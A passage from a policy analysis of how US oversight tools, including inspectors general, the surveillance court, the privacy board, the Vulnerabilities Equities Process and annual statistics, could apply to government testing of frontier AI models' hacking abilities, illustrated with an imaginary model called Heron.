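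Six Republican senators, including Chambliss and Burr, also published a rebuttal, *Minority Views*. One particularly good objection to the study was that its staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The Justice Department had reopened a criminal inquiry in August 2009, so officers at risk of prosecution had good reason not to talk. The staff relied instead on documents, including records of the inspector general's earlier interviews. New interviews might have explained why officers wrote and said what was in those documents.

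The rebuttal's objection about the timing of the briefings is weaker. The senators pointed out that the CIA had been informing the committee since shortly after 17 September 2001, when Bush signed the secret authorisation for the programme. The blog emptywheel, which quotes the passage, accuses them of playing word games. The early briefings may well have covered the authority to detain people, but they could not have described the use of methods that the Justice Department approved almost a year later.

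### Would Congress hear about Heron?

Suppose the NSA tests Heron, the imaginary AI model, before its release. Heron scores 62 against a classified threshold of 60 and becomes a covered frontier model. The table shows which existing rules could require someone to tell Congress.

| Possible trigger | Would the government owe notice? | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | No, because the test is not meant to influence conditions abroad | Nobody |
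| Intelligence activity | Unclear | House and Senate intelligence committees |
| Presidential policy document | Perhaps, but only about the executive order and how officials carry it out | House and Senate intelligence committees |
| Defence special access programme | Only if the department has put the testing in one, and then about the programme | Armed services and appropriations committees |
| Controlled access programme | Only if the NSA has put the testing in one, and then about the programme | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and leaders of both chambers |
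| Cyber weapon | Only if the military develops Heron into one | Armed services and appropriations committees |
| Special access programme in Commerce, Treasury or Homeland Security | Only if the department has created one, and then about the programme | Leaders of both chambers, the department's own committees, and the main House and Senate oversight committees |

Heron's result itself is most likely to reach Congress as an intelligence activity, but the law barely defines that term, specifying only that it includes covert action and financial intelligence. There is a decent argument that the test counts, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and would be using secret methods to learn about a threat to national security. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, expects that the review of AI models will "likely operate as a classified intelligence function".

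The opposing argument is also reasonable. The NSA helps protect government computer systems as well as spying on foreigners, and Heron is an American product that its maker submitted voluntarily. CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, does similar tests. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, defines intelligence activities as those that agencies conduct under that order, and a separate order covers the AI tests. The definition does not bind Congress, but a government lawyer who wanted to avoid sending a notice would probably cite it.

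Even if the test is an intelligence activity, the NSA's director decides whether it is significant enough for a written notice. The directive supports sending one because the result could have a major effect on national security. If the director decided on 10 March that the result was reportable, the notice would be due by 24 March. There would be no deadline if the director decided otherwise or never considered the question. The official who set the threshold and applied it to Heron would therefore also control whether Congress was told about the result.

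The notice might not be very informative. It must contain the relevant facts, their significance and the part each agency played, but an agency could cover these in a page or two. The committees could then ask how many times the NSA had run the test and request any transcripts it had kept.

The committees may already have a right to learn more about the testing scheme. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of policy directives and guidance* requires the director of national intelligence to notify them within 15 days when the president issues a policy directive or "similar policy document" that gives an intelligence agency a task. If an executive order counts, the notice for Executive Order 14409 was due by 17 June 2026, though it would have added little because the order was public. The director must also send the committees any guidance he issues on carrying out such a document, which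 could reveal more about how the tests work. This duty does not clearly cover guidance from the NSA's director or the defense secretary, who received the task directly.

The rules on special access programmes would apply only if officials had created such a programme for the AI tests. Classifying a benchmark does not by itself create one, and there is no public evidence that the tests are in one. If they are, the relevant committees should have received notice before the testing started, but they would not automatically receive another each time a model such as Heron passed the threshold.

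The civilian departments answer to other committees. The House science committee and the Senate commerce committee mainly oversee CAISI's work at the Commerce Department. The homeland security committees oversee CISA, and the finance and banking committees oversee the Treasury. These committees can hold hearings and ask for documents, but none of the notification laws requires the departments to tell them about Heron. The U.S. Code would require a department to notify its committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme for AI testing. Another provision requires notice to congressional leaders about certain sensitive programmes that the other laws do not cover, and it might apply to a programme run from the White House.

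Suppose CAISI also tests Heron and finds much weaker hacking skills than the NSA did. The difference could mean that one of the tests was faulty. The intelligence committees might hear about the NSA's result and the science committee might hear about CAISI's, but no committee would automatically receive both.

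## Surveillance programmes: inspectors general, court review and public statistics

Senate staff read the CIA's own cables and discovered that the agency had misinformed Congress. An inspector general can read an agency's files routinely, without a committee vote. Inspectors general, a special court and an independent board oversee the US government's surveillance programmes, and the government publishes annual statistics on the programmes. Each of these checks reveals problems that the others miss, but two have become much weaker since January 2025.

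### What an inspector general can do

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to put independent auditors inside the departments. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments, and the Senate confirms them. Under the U.S. Code, the head of a department generally may not stop its inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry.

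The U.S. Code gives inspectors general a right to "timely access to all records" about their own agency's programmes. Apart from a special procedure for grand jury material, only a statute that mentions inspectors general and expressly limits their access can override this right. Congress strengthened the right in 2016, after the FBI had withheld some records and Justice Department lawyers had argued that "all records" had exceptions. Neither a nondisclosure agreement between CAISI and a developer nor Executive Order 14409 is a statute, so their confidentiality terms should not keep an inspector general from seeing the test results.

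An inspector general can also subpoena records from outside the federal government, and a court can enforce the subpoena. An inspector general could probably use this power to get a developer's own copies of the results, but cannot subpoena federal agencies. If an agency unreasonably refuses to hand over records, the inspector general must report the refusal to the head of the agency, which helps little if the head ordered it. The law also lets inspectors general hire outside experts, and they would probably need to, because few government auditors know how to run a cyber range.

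Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year through the head of the agency, who may add comments but may not change the text. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the inspector general can write to the head at once, and the head has seven days to send the letter to Congress. Suppose Commerce's inspector general learned on 1 April that an official had softened the warning about Heron, the imaginary AI model. The regular report on that period might not reach Congress until 30 November, but an urgent letter could arrive by about 8 April.

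Employees can take complaints to an inspector general, who must normally protect their identity. Staff on secret intelligence programmes can use a special procedure to report an "urgent concern". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. An NSA employee worried about an AI test could probably use this procedure only if the test counts as an intelligence activity, and it is unclear whether it does.

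The procedure failed in 2019, when Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, held back a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it about three weeks late. Trump removed Atkinson the following year.

The president can remove any of these inspectors general, but must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (statute quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). According to the Washington Times (2025), the current wording comes from a 2022 law that Congress passed after Trump removed two inspectors general in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them.

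### When a department head can stop an inquiry

The Act makes exceptions for several security departments. At the Defense Department, the secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry if it requires access to certain sensitive information, such as intelligence or operational plans, and stopping it is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then tell the armed services committees and the main oversight committees within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

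The attorney general and the secretaries of the Treasury and of Homeland Security have similar powers, and they too must explain any use of them in a notice that reaches Congress. The director of national intelligence can stop the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The Act gives the secretaries of commerce and energy no such power, so on paper an inquiry into CAISI would be harder to stop than one into the NSA.

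A secretary who uses one of these powers has to notify Congress, but an inspector general can decide not to begin an inquiry without notifying anyone. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* (spring 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Platte Moring, the Defense Department's inspector general, put on hold a staff proposal to examine how the military chose targets for its strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review "could become highly political". A review of how the NSA tested the AI of a company that was feuding with the White House could easily raise the same worry.

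### The FBI's surveillance applications

The FBI normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it can secretly monitor someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Its application must show probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Nobody tells the target, so nobody in the courtroom can point out false statements or omissions, and the judges depend heavily on the FBI's honesty and care.

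In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, published a review of four FBI applications for court permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. They found 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had previously given information to another US agency, and an FBI lawyer had altered an email about that relationship. The lawyer later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open its wider investigation, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory.

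The Page case could have been exceptional, so Horowitz's auditors began a broader check. They visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from 2014 to 2019, all targeting "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. The FBI's Woods Procedures required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. The auditors compared the statements with the files.

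Horowitz reported the first results in March 2020. The FBI could not find the files for four applications. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst one. They had not yet judged how much the problems mattered or looked for supporting documents elsewhere.

The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed the 29 applications themselves and reported 209 errors to the court, four of which they considered material. Horowitz's final audit, in September 2021, counted more than 400 cases in which the FBI had not followed the Woods Procedures. In many of these cases, the FBI later found support for the statement outside the file. The audit is strong evidence of careless record-keeping, but much weaker evidence that the FBI regularly misled the court about anything important.

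The 29 applications were also not a random sample, so their error rate may not hold for the rest. Four of the 29, or about 14 per cent, had missing files. When the FBI checked more than 7,000 applications, it found at least 183 with missing or incomplete files, or less than 3 per cent.

The government had already been checking applications for accuracy. Horowitz's auditors looked at internal reviews of 42 applications, which had recorded about 390 problems in 39 of the applications. But field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine, which gave agents time to tidy the files. FBI headquarters had also made little use of the results to look for wider weaknesses.

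None of these errors would have been obvious from the applications alone. Comparing an application with its Woods file can expose an unsupported statement, but it will usually miss an omission, because agents put documents in the file to support what they wrote. Horowitz's staff found the omissions about Page by searching the FBI's other records.

The same is true of an AI test. Suppose the testers write in their report on Heron that three attempts to break into a network failed, and they attach the three transcripts. An inspector who reads them will find that the report is accurate. But the testers left out a fourth attempt, which succeeded, and the inspector could discover it only by checking the computer's full log of runs. An inspector general therefore needs all the records, even with time to read only a sample of the transcripts.

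### The surveillance court and its advisers

The surveillance court approved all four Page applications. It could not have found most of the errors by itself, but it had powers that Horowitz lacked. Eight days after his December 2019 report, the presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, publicly ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate. The court appointed David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, to assess the government's response. In April 2020 it ordered the government to report on the errors in the 29 applications. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two Page applications had not shown probable cause.

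Kris was one of the court's outside advisers. Since 2015 the law has required the court to have at least five such advisers available, including experts in privacy, civil liberties or communications technology who are eligible for security clearances. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. Ordinary applications usually go ahead without an adviser. An adviser can challenge the government's legal argument and explain unfamiliar technology, but would seldom find a missing document in the FBI's files.

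The same 2015 law requires the director of national intelligence to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as practicable. The published opinions have revealed repeated violations of the court's rules and legal interpretations that Congress and the public could then debate. Officials can still black out passages, and an opinion may come out long after the events it describes.

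No court has a comparable role in AI testing. The government can test Heron without a judge's permission because the developer agrees to the test. It can also leave the results unpublished without anyone's approval.

### Two annual figures

Each year the director of national intelligence must publish statistics on surveillance. Some cover section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government could collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. The government had about 292,000 targets under section 702 in 2024. That year the FBI ran about 5,500 searches of the collected messages using terms linked to US persons, such as a name or an email address, down from about 57,000 in 2023.

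The first figure shows the public roughly how large the programme is. The second suggests that the FBI searched for Americans much less often after Congress and the court criticised its earlier searches. Neither figure shows how many Americans' messages the government collected because they had written to a foreign target, or whether any particular search was justified.

The figures also depend on what officials decide to count. For 2022 the government reported about 204,000 searches in total, or about 119,000 when repeated searches for the same term were counted only once. The report explained both methods, but NIST did not explain how it counted CAISI's evaluations. A yearly count of AI tests would be more useful if it included a definition of an evaluation, separate figures for American and foreign models, and the number of tests that uncovered a serious problem.

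### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that examines how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. Its five members, no more than three of them from the same party, can read classified records. The board can consider whether a programme is wise and useful, which a court considering one application would rarely do.

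In January 2014 the Board reported on an NSA programme that collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. It concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The Board's independent judgement was especially useful because its members had seen the secret evidence and the government had defended the programme's value for months. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

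In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the Board needs three to make formal decisions. Two of them sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that July. In 2026 the Supreme Court ended Federal Trade Commission members' protection from dismissal (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, 2026), which weakened the two former Board members' position. There is no public sign that the Board has since regained a quorum.

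The Board's legal remit is counterterrorism, and most tests of hacking skill have no particular connection with terrorism. Congress would probably have to extend that remit for the Board to review AI tests, even if the Board had five members.

### The dismissals of inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired inspectors general across the government in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (Government Executive, 2026) puts the number at 17. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, counts only Senate-confirmed inspectors general and says Trump removed 15 of the 25 then serving. It also calls the firings illegal (CBPP, 2025). Trump fired the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate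 eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (AM 920 The Answer).

Eight of them sued because Congress had received neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law requires. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Act but refused to reinstate them, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. She reasoned that if she did, the president could give proper notice and remove them 30 days later, and that losing 30 days of work was not the irreparable harm needed to justify a court order.

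Judge Reyes put off deciding whether the inspectors general could win another remedy, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided the Federal Trade Commission case. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for final arguments, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. No final ruling is publicly known, so the president has so far faced no penalty for ignoring the notice rule.

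The law has worked better at controlling who fills the vacancies temporarily. The 2022 changes require an acting inspector general to be the office's "first assistant" or to come from a senior post in an inspector general's office. Executive Functions found that the administration had mostly followed this rule, and that most offices were therefore not run by the president's allies. But career officials can come under pressure too. In July 2025 Trump replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, after she told Congress that the department had unreasonably denied or delayed access to information.

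By spring 2026, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees for inspector general, including those for the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a group. Executive Functions judged most of the eight to be unusually close to the president or to the officials they oversee. One of them, T. March Bell at the Department of Health and Human Services, described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". Three others whom Trump nominated around that time looked more conventional, since at least two had worked for an inspector general before.

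At the end of 2025, 55 per cent of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from CREW, a group that campaigns against corruption. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) cites a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, that the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024.

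Some inspectors general still investigate powerful people. In March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, at Homeland Security, told Congress that the department's leaders had "systematically obstructed" his work, including an inquiry into a $220 million advertising campaign. The department's top lawyer had urged him not to discuss the matter with Congress. Steven Stebbins, then the acting inspector general at the Defense Department, finished a report very critical of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the report, and according to Executive Functions, this protected Stebbins. Cuffari may have been protected because the White House also seems to have wanted his department's secretary gone.

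The vacancies were still causing disputes in late 2026. In November a Senate committee considered Dennis Kirk, a co-author of the conservative policy plan Project 2025, for the post of Interior Department inspector general, which an acting official had held since the 2025 firings. Kirk promised "absolutely independent oversight", but Democrats were sceptical, according to KJZZ's *Project 2025 co-author considered as top Interior Department watchdog* (2026). Democrats will have a Senate majority from January 2027 and could then block such nominees and give a sympathetic inspector general some of the backing that helped Stebbins.

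### Who could inspect the AI tests

Several inspectors general already have authority over the agencies that test AI models. The table lists the main one for each agency and whether the Inspector General Act lets a department head stop an inquiry on security grounds.

| Body involved in AI testing | Main inspector general | Can a department head stop an inquiry? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department | No |
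| NSA | The NSA's own, and the Defense Department's | The defence secretary can stop the department's |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Yes |
| Treasury Department | Treasury | Yes |
| NNSA | Energy Department | No |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, White House science office, Super Intelligence Force | None | Does not apply |

The inspector general for the intelligence agencies can also examine programmes that the director of national intelligence is responsible for. That could cover some of the NSA's work and some of Jay Clayton's work as director, but probably not his work as head of the White House force.

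The White House offices have no inspector general, which matters because many of the year's most disputed decisions reportedly came from them. If Commerce's inspector general wanted to know why CAISI stopped publishing, the Act would give access to every email CAISI had sent or received on the subject. But the inspector general could only request the National Cyber Director's internal emails, and another agency has to supply information only "insofar as is practicable" and if its own legal restrictions allow. The inspector general could therefore find out what CAISI's staff were told to do, but perhaps not why.

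Oversight of a test can also be split between two inspectors general. If CAISI and the NSA disagreed about Heron, Commerce's inspector general would have a right to CAISI's transcripts and the NSA's inspector general would have a right to the NSA's transcripts, but neither could insist on seeing both.

No inspector general is publicly known to have announced or finished a review of government AI testing, and neither is the GAO, though a classified review could exist. Still, Commerce's inspector general could examine much of CAISI's work without access to a classified programme, because the centre leads unclassified evaluations.

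The GAO is the obvious body to review multiple departments because its authority is not limited to one. It can also examine some White House activities. However, it cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so it might be unable to examine the NSA's tests if the NSA did not cooperate.

The GAO's leadership is also uncertain. In November 2026, after the office had gone most of a year without a permanent head, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the second-in-command at the White House budget office, according to Talking Points Memo's *With Democrats on the Cusp of Control*. Senate Republicans were trying to confirm him before the new Congress arrived, although at least one, John Curtis, objected. The head serves a fifteen-year term, which protects an independent head from the White House but would also make a partisan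 one hard to remove.

### Joint reviews by several inspectors general

Congress has already required inspectors general from different departments to work together. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies and the government to exchange technical details of hacking attempts. Companies worried about handing over confidential information, and privacy groups about what the government would do with it, so Congress required the inspectors general to issue a joint report every two years.

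The law assigned this work to the inspectors general of seven bodies: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Together they oversee nearly every agency known to test AI models for the US government. They must examine whether the agencies' rules are adequate, whether officials have classified the information properly, how officials have used it, and what barriers have kept them from sharing it. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The inspectors general published joint reports in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023.

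Congress could adapt this arrangement to AI testing fairly easily. Each office would read its own agency's records, and the joint team would compare the results. The team could then ask why CAISI and the NSA had reached different conclusions about Heron, and send the secret part of the answer to Congress in the annex. A report every two years would come too late to affect a model's release, because developers now replace their leading models within months. The report would be more useful for finding repeated mistakes, such as too few attempts or missing transcripts.

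The joint reviews would still depend on the inspectors general who carried them out, and they would not give anyone a right to the White House's records. The existing duty to produce joint reports is part of the 2015 Act, which expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived the Act with short extensions, the second of which ran to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed the Act since, the duty has lapsed too. A similar duty for AI testing would be safer in a permanent statute of its own.

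## Secret software flaws: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Inspectors general usually examine secret work after officials have done it, but when a US agency finds a flaw in a company's software, a board from several departments decides whether the agency may keep the flaw secret. The government calls this the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" are the interests each agency has at stake. Congress requires a short public report on the process every year. This requirement could serve as a model for AI testing, but the government is known to have released only one report.

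A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. An intelligence agency can use a zero-day to break into an adversary's computers until someone fixes the flaw. Meanwhile, criminals or foreign spies may find the same flaw and use it against anyone else who runs the software.

### From a secret policy to a public one

The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014, when officials acknowledged it while denying a press report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and did so internally, according to Kim Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* in Zero Day.

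In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools. In May 2017 attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The tool relied on a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly exploited for years. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

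These attacks added to public concern that the government was hoarding flaws, and in November 2017 the White House published a new charter for the process, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) but still called the process "highly secretive".

### What the charter requires

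Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), an agency should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable" and "overriding" interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An agency that finds a flaw must submit it for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The submission describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends whether to disclose it. The NSA acts as the secretariat and handles the paperwork.

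The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those agencies then have five business days to say whether they have an interest and agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to meet and look for a compromise. If the experts cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if its members cannot agree.

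The board has members from ten bodies: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the White House budget office. An agency that loses a vote can contest it through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The software's maker cannot appeal because it does not know the flaw exists.

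The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a fix.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how useful the flaw is, whether agencies have an alternative, and whether disclosure would expose their sources or methods.
- Commerce: how relations with industry would suffer if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out.
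- International relations: how the decision could affect American partnerships abroad.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. The board also has intermediate options, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling selected organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

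Some flaws never reach the board because the charter makes exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with foreign governments or private companies that restrict disclosure. The details of these exceptions are in a classified annex. Agencies must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have left out.

### The resemblance to AI testing

Suppose the NSA is testing the imaginary Heron and watches it break into a simulated hospital network through a previously unknown software flaw. The flaw should normally go through the VEP, and the software's maker might learn of it within a few weeks. But no board has to consider whether to tell anyone that Heron can find such flaws.

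The NSA could gain from keeping both secrets, because it could use the flaw against foreign networks that run the same software and use Heron to find more flaws. Either secret would put hospitals at risk, since a criminal might discover the same flaw or get access to a model as capable as Heron. The CIA and the NSA have the same conflict of interest over an ordinary zero-day, which is why the charter gives other departments a vote.

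The comparison has limits. Heron's developer knows about the test and will probably hear something about the result, while a software company does not know that the government is keeping a flaw in its product secret. A fix can also remove a software flaw permanently, but a developer may be unable to remove a model's hacking skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming. A board for AI findings would therefore often have to choose between safeguards, a delay and a warning to possible victims.

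### What Congress and the public must learn

In December 2019, Congress added a requirement to Title 50 of the U.S. Code that the director of national intelligence send the intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted, the number they disclosed to makers or the public, and the number, by category, that they excluded from review.

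Each report must have an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws the government disclosed and the number of those it knows to be fixed. Since March 2022 the director has had to publish the appendix. The committees can estimate how many flaws the government withheld by subtracting the number disclosed from the number submitted, but the public cannot, because the number submitted stays secret.

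The law also requires intelligence agencies to tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit. That duty does not clearly cover a change in how the board decides which flaws to keep secret. The process is still only a policy, so a president could tell the board to favour secrecy without asking Congress to change any law.

### The one published report

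The latest public figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new submissions. The other ten came from earlier years, so agencies had kept them secret until the board reversed its decision.

The figures in the appendix do not show how many flaws the government kept. Officials had previously said that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. The appendix would have given the same figures whether they disclosed 90 per cent of the new submissions in 2023, reviewing about 32 and keeping about three, or only half, reviewing 58 and keeping 29.

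The stockpile also includes flaws from earlier years, so even the true number kept in 2023 would not reveal its size. The appendix does not give the board's reasons for reconsidering the ten older flaws or how long agencies had held them. If someone else had started exploiting them, that would be useful evidence about the risk of keeping others.

The number of flaws disclosed is also a poor measure of their importance. A flaw in an operating system used by every hospital counts the same as one in an obscure program. In 2026 only about one in 431 newly published flaws was known to have been used in an attack, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The flaws that government agencies find are probably more useful to attackers than most, because the agencies look for ones they can exploit.

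ODNI reported the number of fixed flaws as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. The law requires a count only of flaws "known to have been patched", so an agency that never checks has nothing to report. Checking 39 flaws a year should be fairly easy, because software makers usually announce their fixes.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, made the appendix public around the end of the Biden administration, more than a year after the period it covers. According to Zero Day, ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018, but none for any other year is publicly known. ODNI has, however, regularly published statistics on surveillance. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Intelligence Community Transparency Report* covers the seventh edition of these statistics.

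### The main dispute over the process

Critics object most strongly to the exception for confidential agreements. A company that sells the same zero-day to several customers will want a nondisclosure agreement, since the flaw loses its value once the software's maker fixes it. The government can therefore buy a flaw under terms that keep the board from reviewing it. A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities*, requires yearly reports on flaws that intelligence agencies buy, but the reports may be classified.

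AI tests could create a similar problem. Executive Order 14409 promises developers nondisclosure terms, and a broad enough agreement might keep a flaw discovered by Heron out of the process. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they allow agencies to tell the makers of the affected software about such flaws.

The complaint that intelligence agencies dominate the board is harder to judge. The CIA, ODNI and the Defense Department have three of the ten seats, and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, also has reasons to keep flaws secret. If each body has one vote, these four do not have a majority. But the NSA runs the secretariat and often knows most about the flaw, so it could have more influence than the Defense Department's single seat suggests. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public does not know how often "offensive agencies" outvote "defensive agencies".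 Publishing the vote totals would largely settle whether intelligence agencies dominate.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can judge the risks well, no matter who sits on it. She says that Microsoft itself struggles to estimate how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code, and that the government knows less.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the 2017 charter, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). He considered weighing the risks and benefits a vital government responsibility. This is a good argument for keeping some flaws secret but a much weaker one for hiding how many, because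 an adversary could not learn from a total which software to repair.

### The pressure from AI in 2026

No change to the charter in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known, but AI has made its timetable look slow. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious zero-days, more than 99 per cent of which were still unfixed. A board that meets once a month can discuss 39 flaws a year individually, but not thousands.

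AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because it makes other people more likely to find it. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 6 per cent of them within a year. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was seeing the same flaws independently rediscovered more often, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. It therefore shortened its wait from 90 days to 30 before publishing serious flaws. Under the charter, the board may wait a year before it reconsiders a flaw it has kept secret.

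Jason Healey of Columbia University and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the expected surge of flaws demands changes to the process. In May 2026, 35 House members from both parties had asked the White House for a broader plan covering several kinds of sensitive AI findings, including biological and nuclear ones. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* reports that they wanted rules on what to publish, what to share only with trusted defenders, and what to keep inside government. Such rules would amount to an equities process for AI tests. The White House has since launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for fixing flaws, but its announcement did not specify how long participants may withhold findings, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

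### A yearly public count for AI tests

An annual report on AI tests could fit on one page, as the VEP appendix does, but it would need better figures. The table shows possible entries, with invented numbers.

| Line | What the government would count | Imaginary year |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Each model once, however many agencies test it, with separate figures for American and foreign models | 24 (18 American, 6 foreign) |
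| Models tested before release | Models that an agency received before the public did | 11 |
| Thresholds passed | Models that crossed an official danger threshold, by type of danger, and any changes to the thresholds | 3 for hacking, 1 for biology; 1 threshold raised |
| Serious findings | Dangerous abilities or weak safeguards that testers judged to need action | 45 |
| Findings sent to developers | Serious findings that the developer received, and how many it has since addressed | 40 sent, 31 addressed |
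| Findings withheld | Serious findings that the developer has not received, by reason | 3 for intelligence use, 2 awaiting a decision |
| Releases delayed or limited | Cases in which the government ordered or requested a delay or restriction | 1 by order, 1 by request |

The line for all serious findings gives the total that the VEP appendix lacks, so a reader can see that the agencies sent 40 of 45 findings to developers and kept five. To fill in the line on addressed findings, agencies would have to follow up. Counting informal requests as well as orders would include cases such as the delay of GPT-5.6.

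The classified version could name the models and explain each withheld finding to the committees. It could also list how many attempts testers made for each result, since the public count would not show that they gave up on Heron after three tries.

Officials have good reasons to hide the details of some tests, but these totals would not give an attacker a method or a target. Small numbers could still identify a company. If only one American model crossed the biology threshold, reporters might guess which, and customers might avoid it before the developer had fixed its safeguards. The government could publish a range, such as "one to four", or withhold that figure until the safeguards were fixed. It should still publish the rest of the report on time, including any zeros, so that readers don't confuse a missing report with a year without dangerous findings.

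## Weapons testing: an independent tester that reports to Congress

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports each year on weapons tests, is the nearest American model for a government tester of AI, because companies build the weapons, many of the results are secret, and a statute sets out what Congress must receive. The Pentagon kept DOT&E's yearly report on a public website for decades, until July 2026. By contrast, the government is known to have released only one of the yearly reports that Congress requires on secret software flaws.

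In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. Engineers have usually checked the weapon against its technical specifications by then, but a rifle can meet its specifications and still jam in a muddy trench.

### Why Congress created the office

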